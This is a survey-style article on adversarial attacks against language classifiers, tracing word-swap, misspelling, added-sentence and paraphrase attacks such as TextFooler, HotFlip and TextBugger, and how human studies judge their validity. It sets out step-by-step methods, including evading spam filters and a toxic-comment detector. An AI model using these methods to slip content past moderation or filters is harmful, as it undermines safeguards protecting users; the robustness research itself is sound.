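# How realistic are adversarial attacks on language models? The critiques and the surveys of robustness in natural language understanding

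## Adversarial examples and why text differs from images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. The idea comes from image recognition. Since 2016 researchers have applied it to natural language understanding (NLU), the family of tasks in which a model must interpret text, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A typical attack takes a review that the model classifies correctly, replaces a few words with supposed synonyms and checks whether the model's answer changes. Researchers often report very high success rates for such attacks, but whether these show that the models are fragile depends on how the swaps changed the text. The model's new answer may be correct if the swaps turned a warm review into a lukewarm one, and the error may never occur in practice if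 they produced a sentence that nobody would write. From 2020 on, researchers who re-tested published attacks found both problems in many of them.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a wrong class they had chosen. A computer stores a picture as a long list of pixel values, here scaled from 0 to 1, so the search could change every value by a tiny amount. The altered photographs looked just like the originals, but the network labelled a whole series of them "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 examples was about 0.0065.

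A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, counted an alteration as tiny if it changed no pixel's value by more than a bound ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. In their demonstration on photographs, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

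They also explained why such small changes can fool a model. In a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can change every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the total. The total then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and 100,000 pixel values, the total rises by 7, though no single pixel has visibly changed. For a deep network, the attacker gets the direction for each pixel value from the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if that value rose slightly.

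Even for images, the bound ε stands in for a human judgment. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range, because people can still read such digits easily. A simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. For photographs and a small ε, though, hardly anyone would dispute that judgment, and the definition is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from two pictures that look identical to people but that a network classifies differently.

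### Why words do not behave like pixels

Text is discrete, so no word lies seven thousandths of the way from "good" to "bad". The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that this makes it unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that an attacker cannot simply compute a gradient with respect to a word and follow it.

Word embeddings partly allow attackers to use the methods that work on images. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, built so that related words have similar lists, and an attacker can change those numbers slightly as if they were pixels. However, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that the changed list may match no word at all. The attacker can move to the nearest real word, but Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018)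 warn in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that swapping words for their neighbours without regard to syntax yields sentences that look odd to a reader.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of distance. "The museum is now open" and "The museum is not open" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while changing "film" to "movie" takes five single-letter edits and keeps the meaning. Zhang and colleagues observe that changing individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal, whereas deleting a negation can reverse the sentiment of a sentence.

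Readers can also see the perturbation, the change made to the original. A person may notice it, and a spelling or grammar checker may undo it before the text reaches the model.

An attacker cannot change words invisibly, but can alter the character codes that computers use to store text, because the screen does not show all of them. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) inserted invisible characters, swapped letters for near-identical ones and used hidden codes to reorder or delete characters. One such change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three were enough to break most of them. Boucher and colleagues' remedy is to clean the input before the model processes it. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested visible and invisible changes against spam filters for text messages, keeping only those that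 survived delivery to a phone.

### A definition that needs a reader

With invisibility gone, the definition has to rest on the right answer. Write f(x) for the model's answer on a text x, and y for the right answer. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

- f(x) = y: the model was right about the original;
- y is still the right answer for x′;
- f(x′) ≠ y: the model is wrong about the altered text.

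Zhang and colleagues express the condition on the right answer by requiring that an ideal model would still answer y, but nobody has such a model. Although a program can compare f(x′) with y almost instantly, for most of these tasks only people can tell whether y is still correct.

Attacks require too many checks for people to do them all. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) report in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that their attack sent an average of 1,134 queries to one model for each long film review. Attacks therefore rely on constraints, which are automatic tests that an altered text must pass to count. Jin and colleagues call an adversarial example valid if the model's answer changes and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim is a computed similarity score. Here ε is the minimum similarity score, whereas for images it is the maximum size of a change. Human judges afterwards assessed 100 test sentences from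 each of two datasets. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also describes adversarial examples in terms of similarity, for instance under some distance metric.

The usual score is cosine similarity. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, processes both texts, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, pictured as arrows:

cos(p, q) = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …) / (length of p × length of q)

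Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per sentence, (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the altered text. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The original would score exactly 1 against (6, 8), which points in the same direction, and 0 against (−4, 3), which is at a right angle to it. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

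Two words can get a high score without meaning the same thing, because the score measures only whether their lists of numbers point in similar directions. Word embeddings rest on the assumption that words found in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" appear in much the same contexts, so their lists can be close. Several attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart.

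### Tasks, datasets and victim models

Most of the work concerns four tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a text is positive or negative. In topic classification, it decides what the text is about, and in question answering, it answers a question about a passage. In textual entailment, also called natural language inference, the model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Alzantot and colleagues gave their model the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis that a runner wants to head for the finish line. The model correctly answered, with 86% confidence, that the hypothesis follows. When they changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis, the model changed its answer to "contradiction".

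The same few datasets recur throughout the literature. The sizes below are those that Jin and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Task | Contents | Training examples | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (also Rotten Tomatoes) | Sentiment | Single sentences about films | 9,000 | 20 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | Whole film reviews | 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp | Sentiment | Customer reviews; 1–2 stars negative, 4–5 positive | 560,000 | 152 |
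| AG News | Topic | News items: world, sports, business, science/technology | 120,000 | 43 |
| SNLI | Entailment | Sentence pairs derived from image captions | 570,000 | 8 |
| MNLI (also MultiNLI) | Entailment | Pairs from speech, fiction, government reports | 433,000 | 11 |

GLUE, another name that comes up often, is a collection of nine English NLU tasks, MNLI among them, on which researchers compare models.

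The model under attack is called the victim model. In the early papers it is often an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary, using "gates" to control what enters and leaves it. From 2019 it is usually BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT processes all the words of a text together, so its representation of each word depends on the words before and after it. Google trained BERT on a large body of general text, and researchers then train it a little further on their own task.

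Every attack also has a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Those outputs may include the model's confidence in each answer, which shows whether a swap brought the attacker closer to their goal. If the outputs contain only the label, the search is harder.

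Attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attack finds an altered version that the model gets wrong. After-attack accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model answers correctly both before and after the attack. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide from the makers of an open-source library for running attacks, gives an example with 200 MR reviews and an LSTM. The model got 43 wrong before the attack, leaving 157. The attack succeeded on 128 of those and failed on 29, so the success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%, and the after-attack accuracy is 29/200, or 14.5%.

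That calculation leaves out human readers, and a recent attack on the same old datasets, described in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), shows how much this can matter. Guo and colleagues tested their own method and four rivals against BERT, with 100 queries allowed per MR review, and all five reached a success rate of 93.57%. Ten volunteers then labelled the sentiment of 50 altered reviews from each method. On average they gave the original label between 62.8% and 70.4% of the time, on a task where guessing would score about 50%. Guo and colleagues take their method's 70.4%, the best of the five, as confirmation that it preserves meaning, which is a generous reading. They give no human score for the unaltered reviews, so some of the shortfall may have been there from the start, but GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the originals correctly, which suggests that the swaps caused most of it. On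 the much longer IMDB reviews, the weakest method scored 64.4% and the other four between 86.9% and 90.6%.

### What "realistic" runs together

Jin and colleagues say that an altered text should not only cause a wrong answer, but also keep its original label, keep its meaning, and look natural and grammatical to human readers. This report calls such a text label-preserving, meaning-preserving and natural. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) list four constraints, separating whether the text is grammatical from whether it arouses suspicion. A text can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

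An adversarial edit should preserve the text's correct label. If "The ending is a delight" becomes "The ending is a disappointment", a sentiment model that switches to "negative" is correct, so the edit does not reveal an error.

Preserving a text's meaning is usually harder than preserving its label. Changing "The soup was wonderful" to "The bread was wonderful" preserves the label, since both are positive, but the diner is now praising something else. That is acceptable in a test of sentiment classification, but not in a test of question answering about the meal. Very occasionally, preserving the label is harder. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that classifies passages as modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

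An ungrammatical text may still be natural. Readers can follow "The rooms was clean and quiet" as easily as "The rooms were clean and quiet", and many genuine reviews contain similar errors.

The opposite happens when "The staff were friendly and quick" becomes "The personnel were amicable and expeditious". The grammar is sound and the meaning roughly intact, but the sentence reads as though someone chose the words from a thesaurus. How suspicious that looks depends on the setting, since a phrase that stands out in a child's homework may pass unnoticed in an academic paper.

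Another question is whether any attacker would do this. A spammer who turns "Win a free phone today" into "W1n a fr3e ph0ne today" makes the tampering obvious, but this doesn't matter to the spammer as long as the filter lets the message through and the recipient understands it. A flawless paraphrase of a film review may pass every other test but be of no use to anyone. Researchers have argued since 2018 over how much weight to give the attacker's aims.

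## The first attacks on text models, 2016 to 2018

### Swapping words by gradient

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted the gradient method from images to text. They had white-box access to an LSTM that classified film reviews. For a given word in a review, they computed whether raising each of the 128 numbers in its embedding would make the model more or less confident in its current answer. They then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one that lay most nearly in the direction that would lower this confidence, substituted it for the original, and repeated the process with other words until the model's answer changed.

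The attack flipped the model's classification of all 2,000 reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of an average of 71. The model had trained on these reviews and classified all of them correctly before the attack. Its accuracy on new reviews was 78%.

The procedure does nothing to preserve meaning or grammar. In "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the model classified the result as positive. A reader would probably still take that sentence as a complaint, but nine such words in a short review might make it mixed or unreadable. Papernot and colleagues did not show the altered reviews to anyone, and they left grammar to future work. A year later, *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) criticized existing attacks on text for often producing ungrammatical sentences.

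### Adding a sentence instead of changing one

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, argued that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they left the original text alone and added a new sentence to the end of a paragraph. They used SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from its paragraph. They considered an altered paragraph valid if a person would still give the original answer.

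They were also looking for a different weakness. Attacks on images exploit models that react to changes that don't matter. Jia and Liang suspected that reading comprehension models failed to react to differences that do matter, and would accept any sentence that shared enough words with the question. Their main attack, AddSent, builds such a sentence in four steps:

1. It changes the question so that it asks about something else. Nouns and adjectives give way to antonyms, and names and numbers to nearby words in an embedding space. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
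2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had defined 26 types and chosen one fake answer for each, in this case "Central Park".
3. It joins the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each repair the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer. AddSent then tries the surviving versions on the model and keeps the most damaging one.

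A variant, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random and so needs no access to the model at all.

AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten common English words chosen at random and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that gives the model the lowest expected score, based on the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. It makes up to six passes, which can take thousands of queries for one question, and the result is gibberish containing many words from the question. AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words.

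Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "quarterback John Elway", then precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 1,000 questions.

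| Text added to the paragraph | F1, average of four models | F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested |

Jia and Liang also tested twelve models they had not used while developing the attack, and these did little better. Across all sixteen, AddSent lowered the average from 75.4 to 36.4.

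The evidence that AddSent preserves the right answer is good, even though people's scores fell by 13 points. Much of that fall comes from the way AddSent works. It takes the worst result over as many as five added sentences, which gives people up to five chances to make a mistake. With one random sentence, their score fell by only 3.4 points. When the models answered wrongly, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the paragraphs that had fooled one model, and found only one added sentence that could pass as an answer to the question.

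The evidence from human readers is thinner for AddAny, the more damaging attack. Running the search against people would have taken far too many queries, but Jia and Liang could have shown people the strings it found against a model. Instead, they checked 100 of those strings themselves and found none that contradicted the answer. They also didn't ask anyone whether the paragraphs looked natural, and an encyclopaedia article looks unnatural when it breaks off to discuss the NBC division of Central Park. That matters less here than elsewhere, because they wanted to test reading comprehension, not imitate an attacker.

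They also trained a model on AddSent's sentences. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but fell to 39.2 when they changed the set of fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph.

### Misspelling words

Other researchers reasoned that people can read through typos, so that an attack which only misspells words should leave the meaning intact. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a model that reads AG News items letter by letter. Such a model represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which letter it is. Replacing letter a with letter b moves the 1, so the gradient gives an estimate of how much the model's error J would rise:

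estimated rise = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

Here x(a) and x(b) are the entries for the two letters. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every letter at every position, so the attacker does not have to test each change. HotFlip then searches for several flips that work well together. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's prediction from "world", at 57% confidence, to "science/technology", at 95%. When limited to changing 10% of the characters, the attack made the model misclassify more than nine in ten items with at least 90% confidence.

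Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers sort 600 news items by topic, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered items, so people could still identify the topic after the changes. The researchers did not ask the workers whether anything looked wrong with the text.

They also tried swapping whole words, on a model that classifies the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews. Swapping a word is more likely to change the meaning, so they required the two words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps under these rules, or 2% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. Later word-swapping attacks reported far higher success rates, but they allowed more swaps and had looser rules.

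Unlike HotFlip, which needs the model's gradients, DeepWordBug needs only its outputs. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It estimates how much each word matters, for instance by replacing it with an "unknown" marker and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. It then misspells the most important words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting a letter. A model with a fixed vocabulary treats "herat" as an unknown word and loses the information it would have got from "heart". Over eight datasets, DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of a word-based LSTM by an average of 68% of its original value, and that of a letter-based model by 48%.

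Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30 edits per text, which they point out is only 16% of the words in an average email from their spam dataset. But their AG News items average 41 words, and the attack on the LSTM makes one edit per word, so three words in four could end up misspelt. In one of their examples, "gas system to the" became "gsa ststem tp hte". They didn't test the edited texts on readers, and relied on psychological research in which swapped letters slowed reading by about 11%.

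Their spam results also show that a success rate can be a misleading measure of the threat. About 70% of the unknown words in the email dataset occurred in spam, so adding misspellings tended to make genuine email look like spam, which is the opposite of what a spammer wants.

TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), combines character and word changes. For each important word it tries five "bugs": inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike character such as 0 for o, and replacing the word with a near neighbour in an embedding space. It keeps the bug that lowers the model's confidence most, and stops if the sentence-encoder similarity to the original falls below 0.8. Li and colleagues tested it on commercial services. On IMDB reviews, it succeeded every time against Amazon's sentiment analysis, changing 1.2% of the words, and against Microsoft's,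 changing 5.7%. It succeeded 70.1% of the time against Google's sentiment analysis, and 60.1% of the time against Perspective, Google's detector of toxic comments.

Li and colleagues also ran the fullest human study of any of these early attacks. They had 297 crowd workers label original and altered texts and mark anything suspicious in them. The workers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They spotted 30.1% of the bugs introduced by the attack and 38.0% of the errors that were already there. Li and colleagues did not ask them whether an altered text meant the same as its original.

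*ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a competing attack, finds that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average and altered nearly all the web addresses in a set of tweets. It calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate. The damage is so much greater than in Li and colleagues' figures that it must depend heavily on the texts and the model under attack.

### What a spelling checker undoes

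All three attacks are vulnerable to spelling checkers. Gao and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf autocorrector on AG News, where DeepWordBug had cut the LSTM's accuracy from 88% to between 12% and 15%. The autocorrector brought accuracy back to 82% when the attack had inserted letters, 77% when it had swapped them and 62% when it had deleted one per word, but only to 34% when it had deleted two per word.

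Li and colleagues ran TextBugger's output through Microsoft's spelling checker. The attack's success rate on IMDB reviews fell from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft's sentiment service and to 20.8% against Amazon's. The checker corrected less than 10% of the word replacements because they are correctly spelt. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use more of these replacements. The attacker would then lose the advantage of misspellings, which is that readers can recover the original word.

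*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) recommends passing text through a model trained to recognise misspelt words before classifying it. But Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, found that both this approach and a standard spelling checker performed poorly once the attacks included look-alike characters, phonetic spellings and missing spaces. Their own method, which uses BERT to guess words from context, restored such texts about as well as crowd workers did. Spelling correction thus removes the simple typos that made up most of the early attacks, but not the cruder, more visible tampering. Gilmer and colleagues had asked in 2018 whether an attacker needs to avoid visible tampering.

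### Typos that people really make

Unlike the attacks above, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) looked at how people misspell. Belinkov and Bisk collected real errors from French and German Wikipedia edits and from the writing of people learning German and Czech. They inserted these errors into texts to be translated into English, and compared their effects with those of artificial errors made by swapping letters, scrambling the letters within a word, or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. They did not search for the most harmful errors, so the results show how errors affect translation when nobody is trying to fool the model.

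Belinkov and Bisk measured translation quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. One model's score on French fell from 42.5 to 17.4 with real errors, 10.5 with swapped letters and 8.3 with keyboard slips. The comparison is uneven, because they put keyboard slips in every word but real errors only in the 41% of words for which they had found one. Most people get far fewer than 41% of their words wrong, so even the texts with real errors are unrealistic.

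Spelling correction helped less here than it had against the attacks. Google Translate scored 43.3 on the clean French text and 16.7 on the noisy text, and Google's spelling checker raised the noisy score only to 21.4. In Czech the checker lowered the score slightly, because it often suggested many possible word endings and Belinkov and Bisk always accepted the first.

They examined about 40 of the German errors and found that a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were omitted letters. Their artificial errors included neither kind. This may be why a French model that they trained on scrambled words and keyboard slips scored more than 38 on those but only 18.7 on real errors, while one trained on real errors scored 36.0. However, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial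 errors generated in a different way does help with real ones.

Belinkov and Bisk relied mainly on earlier psychology research for evidence of human performance. In their own check, one German speaker translated one scrambled sentence without trouble. They did not test how well people understood the texts with real errors.

### Breeding a misleading review

In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues returned to attacks on whole words, adding safeguards for meaning and grammar. Their attack uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, and needs only the target model's confidence scores.

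Its basic move changes one word. The program picks a word at random, favouring those with many close neighbours, and finds up to eight neighbours in a synonym-adjusted embedding space. A language model, which estimates how likely a word is in its context, keeps the four that fit best. The program tries each of them on the victim and inserts the one that most raises its confidence in the wrong label. The full search then runs as follows:

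1. **Population.** The program applies the basic move to the original text 60 times, which gives 60 slightly different versions.
2. **Selection.** It scores each version by the victim's confidence in the wrong label, and stops if the best version already gets that label. Otherwise the best one goes through to the next generation unchanged. For each of the other 59 places the program draws two parents, giving higher-scoring versions a better chance.
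3. **Crossover.** It builds a child from the two parents by taking each word at random from one or the other. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids", the child may inherit both.
4. **Mutation.** It applies the basic move once to each child, and returns to the selection step, for at most 20 generations.

On IMDB the attack fooled an LSTM on 97% of the reviews the model had classified correctly, changing an average of 14.7% of the words. Alzantot and colleagues had cut the reviews to 100 words, so the attack typically replaced about 15. Repeating the basic word replacement without breeding succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. On SNLI, where the researchers changed only the hypothesis, the attack succeeded 70% of the time and changed 23% of the words, or about two words in a nine-word sentence.

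The safeguards did not always produce good English. One altered review contains the phrases "horrifying choice of actors" and "the one part I regarded slightly funny". The first is odd but keeps the reviewer's opinion. The second is ungrammatical because the attack replaced "considered" with "regarded".

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how similar 100 altered reviews were to their originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues describe as a small difference. But that is closer to the middle of the scale than to "very similar", so the reviews seem to have kept their labels more reliably than their meaning.

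The volunteers did not label any unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches the attack caused. They also saw no examples from SNLI, where the risk was greater because changing one word in a short hypothesis can change whether it follows from the premise. They did not judge grammar or say whether the reviews looked tampered with. Morris and colleagues examined these questions when they re-tested the attack in 2020.

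Researchers continued to use this approach. TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, draws its synonyms from the same kind of adjusted embeddings, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents another genetic algorithm that swaps words to fool pre-trained models.

### Paraphrasing the whole sentence

Two other attacks of 2018 tried to preserve meaning by generating paraphrases and then searching them for one that fooled the model. Ribeiro and colleagues did this to find bugs. Their program, as described in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), paraphrases a sentence until the model's answer changes or a computed similarity score drops below a threshold. From the successful paraphrases, it extracts general rules, such as replacing "what" before a noun with "which". It discards rules that do not preserve meaning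 and selects a small set that together fool the model on as many inputs as possible. A person then decides which of these rules expose real bugs.

Judging a rule takes much less work than judging every text, but a rule that works for one sentence can spoil another. Replacing "what" with "which" works in "What colour is the car?" but turns "What time is it?" into the unnatural "Which time is it?" Ribeiro and colleagues also had experts write rules, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that the automatically generated rules had a higher success rate.

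Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, changed the structure of sentences and mostly kept the vocabulary. They started with more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, each made up of a sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser, a program that analyses grammatical structure, labelled the form of each sentence. They trained a network on these pairs to take a sentence and a target structure and write a paraphrase in that structure. Given "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", it produced "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

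To attack a model, they paraphrased each example in ten sentence structures and counted the example as broken if the model had classified it correctly but got at least one paraphrase wrong. They broke 41.8% of the examples in a set of film-review sentences and 33.8% in SICK, an entailment dataset of short, simple sentences. Ordinary back-translation, into Czech and back into English, broke about 20% of each dataset.

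Iyyer and colleagues then checked whether these paraphrases were valid, meaning that they preserved the original label. Three crowd workers labelled each of 100 adversarial examples per dataset, and the original label held for 77.1% of the film-review sentences and 77.7% of the SICK pairs. Taken at face value, that would reduce the 41.8% to roughly 32%. The workers did not label the originals, so some of the disagreement may not be due to the paraphrasing.

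They checked meaning separately, on 100 sentences that were not attacks. Workers judged 62.3% of the network's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases, and 18.3% not to be paraphrases at all. The share that lost the meaning is probably higher among successful attacks, because a paraphrase that drops a "not" is more likely than a faithful one to change a model's answer.

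## Synonym-swapping attacks on BERT, 2019 and 2020

Paraphrasing can change a whole sentence at once, which makes the meaning hard to control. In 2019 several groups returned to swapping single words, with new sources of synonyms and automatic filters to remove bad swaps. They also had a stronger model to attack, BERT. Jin and colleagues observed that almost nobody had yet attacked it on text classification. Their attack, TextFooler, became the baseline for several later attacks.

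### How TextFooler works

TextFooler needs only the victim's answers and confidence scores. It begins by ranking the words of a text X by how much the victim relies on them. For each word w, it deletes w and measures how far the victim's confidence F in the right label Y falls:

I(w) = F(Y, X) − F(Y, X without w)

If the deletion changes the victim's answer to another label Z, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in Z:

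I(w) = [F(Y, X) − F(Y, X without w)] + [F(Z, X without w) − F(Z, X)]

It then goes through the words, starting with the highest score:

1. It skips function words such as "the", "when" and "none", because replacing them would damage the grammar.
2. For any other word, it collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a synonym-adjusted embedding space. It drops any whose cosine similarity to the original word is below a threshold δ.
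3. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those whose sentence-encoder score falls below a threshold ε.
5. It submits the surviving versions to the victim. If any of them changes the answer, TextFooler stops and returns the one that scores closest to the original. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers confidence in the right label most, and moves on to the next word.

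TextFooler changed an LSTM's classification of this short review from negative to positive: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The three swaps below are real, but the confidence figures, the order and the rejected candidates are illustrative.

Suppose the LSTM classifies the review as negative with confidence 0.95, leaving 0.05 for positive. Without "contrived", the prediction would change to positive with confidence 0.60, leaving 0.40 for negative. The score for "contrived" is therefore (0.95 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.05) = 1.10. Deleting "totally" lowers confidence in the negative label only to 0.80, for a score of 0.15, and deleting "situations" lowers it to 0.88, for a score of 0.07.

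TextFooler first replaces "contrived". The candidates include "engineered", "artificial" and "contrivance", but TextFooler rejects "contrivance" because it is a noun. "Artificial" would leave the confidence in the negative answer at 0.90, and "engineered" would leave it at 0.74. Neither changes the answer, so TextFooler uses "engineered", which lowers the confidence more. It then replaces "totally" with "fully", which brings the confidence down to 0.58. For "situations", both "circumstances" (0.45) and "conditions" (0.41) would change the answer to positive. TextFooler picks "circumstances", although it lowers the confidence less, because the resulting sentence scores as more similar to the original.

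The review now reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." A reader would still take this as a complaint, so the label is still correct. The meaning has shifted a little, because "engineered," unlike "contrived," mostly isn't a criticism.

### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The success rates in the table are calculated from the two accuracies, and the last column is the share of words changed times the average length of a text.

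| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Words changed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 85.0 | 6.1 | 13 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 93.2 | 13.9 | 21 |
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 3 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 86.7 | 22.0 | 9 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 18.5 | 1–2 |
| MNLI | 85.1 | 9.6 | 88.7 | 15.2 | 2 |

BERT held up slightly better than the older models, but not by much. On IMDB, TextFooler brought an LSTM's accuracy down to 0.3%.

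Ranking words by their importance to the model accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI. The words that matter most to a model are often the ones that carry the sentiment or the topic, so replacing them with inexact synonyms does the most harm to the meaning.

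Testing the altered texts on other models gives an indirect hint of how many kept their label. If a swap changed the right answer, a second model should tend to change its answer too. On IMDB, two other models still gave the original label to about 85% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, about five points below their normal accuracy. On SNLI, two other models gave the original label to 58.2% and 54.6% of the altered pairs, compared with 84.3% and 86.5% of unaltered pairs. Those models may share some of BERT's weaknesses, but the larger drop on SNLI would also be expected if swaps changed the right answer more often in short entailment sentences.

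### What human judges made of the swaps

Jin and colleagues checked 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI. For each task, two native English speakers labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. The labels for an altered sentence and its original agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also scored how similar each altered sentence was to its original, with 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar, and the average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar ratings, out of 5, were slightly lower for the altered sentences than for the originals, at 4.01 against 4.22 on MR and 4.27 against 4.50 on SNLI.

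These scores are good, but they cover only part of the results on BERT. The MR sentences came from the attack on the LSTM. Nobody judged the long reviews, or AG News, where the attack changed the largest share of words. An average similarity of 0.86 could mean, for example, 86 similar sentences and 14 dissimilar ones, or 72 similar and 28 ambiguous. And if the right answer really changed in 15% of the SNLI pairs, BERT was right to change its answer in about one in seven of its supposed errors. But some of that 15% is probably ordinary disagreement, since people often differ on entailment.

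The grammar ratings are not very stable either. *TextFool*, an earlier draft of the paper, reported 3.31 for the altered MR sentences and 3.91 for SNLI, though its attack results were almost identical to those in the later version.

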